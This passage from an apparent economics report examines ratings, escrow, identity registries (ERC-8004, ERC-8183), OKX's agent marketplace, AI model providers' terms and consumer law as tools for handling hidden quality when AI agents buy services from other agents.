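This approach needs a reliable way to mark the answers. School mathematics problems come with an answer key. A few random marking errors mostly made the team's automated version of the rule more cautious, but errors that consistently went in one direction could lead it to approve bad hosts. Preventing this required occasional checks against known correct answers. For contract summaries, those checks would mean paying a lawyer to read some of the contracts.

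## Ratings, contract terms and identity checks in operating markets

People have bought from strangers online since the 1990s, and economists have measured how much ratings and refunds help them. Marketplaces where agents hire agents have copied both, but they are new and have published little about their results. The best evidence still comes from studies of human buyers, mostly on eBay, where buyers normally pay before they see the goods.

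### What a good record was worth on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system. One of the team, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts, prepared pairs of similar lots, and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his usual account and the other to a new one. He packed and shipped everything with the same care, so buyers who paid more for the established name were paying for its record, not better service.

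Across 198 pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to 19% more. If a good record added 8.1% to the price of 70 in the earlier example, the extra 5.7 would keep a provider honest only if buyers caught at least 28% of cheating (with d at 0.95).

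The team then tested bad records by posing as dissatisfied customers and leaving one or two negative ratings on three of the new accounts. The complaints were that the goods were not as described or were in worse condition than the listing said. In 35 further pairs, these accounts did no worse than new accounts with clean records, though a sample this small could easily miss an effect of 8%. Buyers did have a reason to care about earlier complaints. In older eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints got a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of sales, compared with 2.5% for those with exactly one earlier complaint.

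The way a site displays a seller's record can also affect prices. Resnick and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to show it in 2003. Buyers could have calculated it before then, but apparently did not bother. A buying agent could calculate it instantly, although the AI buyers in Agent Bazaar made little systematic use of the ratings they were shown.

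eBay's ratings were also very generous. About half of buyers left one, and only 1% of the ratings sellers received were negative. With so few complaints, a buyer needs a long record to tell a good seller from a mediocre one.

### Sellers on their way out

Cabral and Hortaçsu followed eBay sellers over time in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010). A typical seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and reduced sales much less. Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

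This fits the theory that a seller who plans to leave has little to lose by cheating. But a run of bad luck could also cause the complaints and then drive the seller out. Similarly, the fall in sales may not be due to the rating, because a seller whose service is getting worse may lose customers anyway. The postcard experiment avoids that problem, but it is too small to contradict the larger study.

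An operator of AI agents has no inventory to sell off and can leave a marketplace in minutes. A marketplace could withhold the last few weeks of payments from any operator that leaves. That would help with code that fails its tests the next day, but not with a contract summary whose mistake is discovered two years later.

### Adding refunds to ratings

eBay later promised refunds to buyers whose goods never arrived or did not match the description. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) found that this buyer protection improved the market in two ways. Sellers raised their quality, which reduced moral hazard, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate, which reduced adverse selection. The researchers estimated that total welfare, the combined gain of everyone in the market, rose by 2.9%. Sellers with eBay's badge for good service lost part of their price premium,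 presumably because a refund makes it less risky to buy from a seller without one.

Refunds can also backfire. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay. In their model, protected buyers trust sellers more readily, which attracts dishonest sellers and can lead sellers to cheat more. Consistent with this, Eachnet buyers gave less favourable ratings under stronger protection. The two results may differ because a refund funded by the seller punishes cheating, while one funded by the platform mainly makes buyers less careful.

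Better ratings can improve quality even without refunds. Until May 2008, eBay sellers could retaliate against a bad rating by giving the buyer one, which discouraged complaints. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that quality rose after eBay banned negative ratings of buyers, and attributed between 49% and 77% of the improvement to reduced adverse selection. This suggests that much of the improvement from honest ratings comes from moving business away from poor sellers. That requires sellers who differ in quality, but the simulated market had identical GPT-5.1 providers.

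A platform that awards a badge must also decide what to base it on. Hui, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, describe a trade-off between customer ratings and records of the seller's own behaviour. Ratings are closer to what customers care about, but they partly reflect things the seller can't control, which may discourage effort. Records of behaviour, such as how often the seller cancels orders, avoid that problem but may leave out much of the customer's experience. A marketplace for agents can easily log response times and failed calls, but these don't measure whether, for example, a contract summary is right.

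### Agents hiring agents on OKX

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace called OKX AI in June 2026, after a closed trial with 50 providers. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes one half where builders list agents with their services and prices, and another where agents post jobs and look for someone to do them. Buyers pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value against an ordinary currency.

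Each agent has one permanent identity, which carries its reputation from every kind of job. An entry on the hackathon site HackQuest describes a tool that retrieves an agent's rating, sales and reviews from OKX's records, so a buyer can apparently see more than the price. But a single record for all work can mislead, because an agent could earn excellent ratings from thousands of cheap data lookups and then offer to review contracts.

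The buyer pays immediately for each call to a standard service, but for complex work it uses escrow, which holds the money until the buyer accepts the result. OKX's *Features & Services* recommends escrow when the two sides don't trust each other or when an expensive service needs acceptance. Castro (2026), in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, reports that early demand was for small, repeatable calls, such as market data and risk checks before a transaction. Much of the early trade therefore probably had no acceptance step, and a two-cent contract summary would not have one either.

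OKX (2026) describes a third group of agents, called evaluators, which vote on who is right in a dispute. Each evaluator commits to a sealed vote and reveals it later, so that none can copy the others. Evaluators that run similar models may still make the same mistakes.

It is unclear how much of this worked at launch. The announcement quoted by The Block presents escrow as part of the launch, but Castro wrote a day later that escrow and dispute resolution were "coming soon". The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* covers the launch partners, including GenLayer for dispute resolution. Another partner, the security firm CertiK, checks wallets and tokens, which protects buyers from theft but not from bad work.

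According to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), OKX's marketing chief thinks commerce between agents could be worth a trillion dollars within five years. None of the launch reports gives the number of completed jobs, the average rating or the dispute rate. A public directory shows about 2,000 installations of the instructions that connect an agent to OKX's task market, but an agent can install them and never trade.

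### Payment on one evaluator's word

A draft standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain, shows in detail how escrow between agents can work. In Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), *ERC-8183*, a program on the blockchain holds the money for each job and follows fixed rules:

1. The buyer names a provider, an evaluator and a deadline, and locks the agreed price in the program.
2. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it.
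3. The evaluator accepts the work, and the provider receives the price minus any platform fee. If the evaluator rejects it, the buyer gets everything back.
4. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a full refund.

The program doesn't allow partial payment or appeals. Crapis and colleagues argue that the provider is safe once it has submitted its work, because the buyer can't withdraw the money alone. This is true only if the buyer isn't also the evaluator, which the standard allows. A buyer who is also the evaluator can take delivery, then pay nothing by rejecting good work or letting the deadline pass. An outside evaluator removes this risk but must be competent to judge the work, and few competent evaluators would read a contract for a share of a two-cent payment.

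Providers can compete on price through an optional bidding add-on, which proves that the chosen provider signed the bid. The add-on does not require the buyer to choose the lowest bid, but the text assumes that the buyer is "incentivised to pick the lowest bidder since they are the one paying". In the earlier model, weak providers win every job when buyers choose the lowest bid, unless the evaluator catches enough of their mistakes.

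The standard also recommends that accepted jobs count in favour of the provider's reputation. The usefulness of that record depends on the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator accepts all correct summaries but catches only one wrong one in five. In the 92/55 example, good providers would then have 98% of their jobs accepted and weak ones 91%. Both records look respectable, and a 37-point difference in quality appears as a difference of only about 7 points in acceptance rates.

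Buyers could still use that difference if software applied it for them. Crapis and colleagues suggest add-ons that block providers below a reputation threshold or require extra safeguards for them. Judging by the simulated markets, this may help more than displaying a score.

### Three registries for agents

ERC-8183 leaves identity and reputation to a separate draft. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) extends the A2A protocol with three public registries, so that agents from different organisations can find and assess each other without prior contact.

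The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent in free text. The description may include prices, but doesn't have to. The owner can change the file at any time.

In the reputation registry, buyers leave scores and can link to further details. An agent's owner may not rate its own agent, but the registry can only check this by comparing blockchain addresses, and one person can have any number of them. A provider could set up a false buyer, pay itself two cents for a job and leave a perfect score. It gets the two cents back, so a thousand such reviews cost only transaction fees. To limit this, the registry requires buyers who request an average score to specify whose reviews to include. A newcomer doesn't know which reviewers to trust, so it would need a list from someone else.

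The validation registry addresses hidden quality most directly. A provider asks a validator to check a piece of work, and the validator publishes a result from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, check a cryptographic proof, or check a statement from sealed hardware. Only repeating the job is likely to reveal a wrong answer. The registry only records the result, so the market has to arrange payment for validators and penalties for careless ones.

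The company RNWY says that the ERC-8004 standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and had more than 24,000 registered agents within a week. RNWY has an interest in the standard because it offers an additional trust service for registered agents. Its count doesn't show how many of the agents do paid work or how much of their feedback is genuine.

### What an identity tells the buyer

A provider proves its identity by signing messages with a secret key. Any reputation depends on this proof, because a track record has to belong to an identifiable provider. But an operator can replace the model, the instructions and the suppliers overnight and keep signing with the same key.

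Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else. A careful operator could build an excellent record and sell the identity to a careless one, and later customers would see the same identity number and ratings. There are honest reasons for such a sale, as when one firm buys another, but customers should still treat the agent as new. Transfers on a public blockchain are visible, so buying software could check for them.

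RNWY offers an identity that nobody can transfer. This prevents owners from selling a record, although they could still hand over the secret key. A provider with a bad record can also open a new wallet, which is again the problem of cheap pseudonyms. A marketplace can prevent that only by tying each identity to something scarce, such as a registered company or a large deposit.

De Rossi and colleagues' standard can show that a description belongs to a particular agent. They accept its main limitation, which is that it can't guarantee the agent can do what the description says.

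### What model providers promise

Many agents depend on models that a few large companies rent out under standard terms. In 2025 those companies promised more in their terms about the service's availability than about its quality. Amazon's service agreement for Bedrock, which rents out models from several developers, set a target of 99.9% uptime a month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime. If Amazon missed the target, customers could claim 10% of their bill as a credit, and more for longer failures.

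Customers could also choose a fixed version of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic sold dated versions, which they described as stable, alongside general names that they switched to newer versions from time to time. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model. A dated version helps a buyer that tests quality, because the test results stay relevant for longer. The buyer still has to trust that it is getting the version it chose, and an unofficial reseller may not supply it.

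Anthropic's commercial terms disclaimed any warranty that outputs would be accurate, complete or free of errors, and OpenAI's agreement for businesses likewise gave no assurance of accuracy. Accuracy is harder to guarantee than uptime. Both sides can measure an outage, but they could disagree about whether a summary was good enough, and the provider doesn't control what customers ask.

Whoever sells the finished service therefore bears the risk of bad work. If the operator of the summarising agent guarantees its summaries, it usually cannot recover its losses from the company whose model made the mistake. It would have to charge enough to cover those losses, and a planner that sorts by price would then rank it lower.

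### When the description is false

The law can override some of these terms. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content that a consumer pays for to match its description and be of satisfactory quality. If it doesn't, the consumer can require the trader to repair or replace it. If that is impossible or takes too long, the consumer can get back some or all of the price. A trader can't remove these rights by selling the content "as is".

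A firm that buys through an agent is not a consumer, but it can rely on the Misrepresentation Act 1967. A provider whose false statement of fact persuades a customer to sign a contract may have to pay damages, unless it can prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. This helps buyers when a provider doesn't know its own quality, because one that advertised 91% accuracy without testing would struggle to show reasonable grounds. Courts have yet to settle what counts as persuading a customer when only a program read the advertisement.

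English law generally doesn't require a seller to volunteer information. A provider makes a false statement if it advertises one model and runs another, but not if it omits the model and error rate from its agent card, however poor its work. The blank fields in today's standards therefore protect providers and leave buyers uninformed, and a careful lawyer might advise a provider to keep them blank.

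In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising without waiting for a customer to sue. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests found the tool was 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

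Regulators are well suited to markets where each buyer loses too little to sue, as with summaries that sell for two cents. But the FTC needs a person or company to bring a case against, and a wallet address in a public registry does not identify one.
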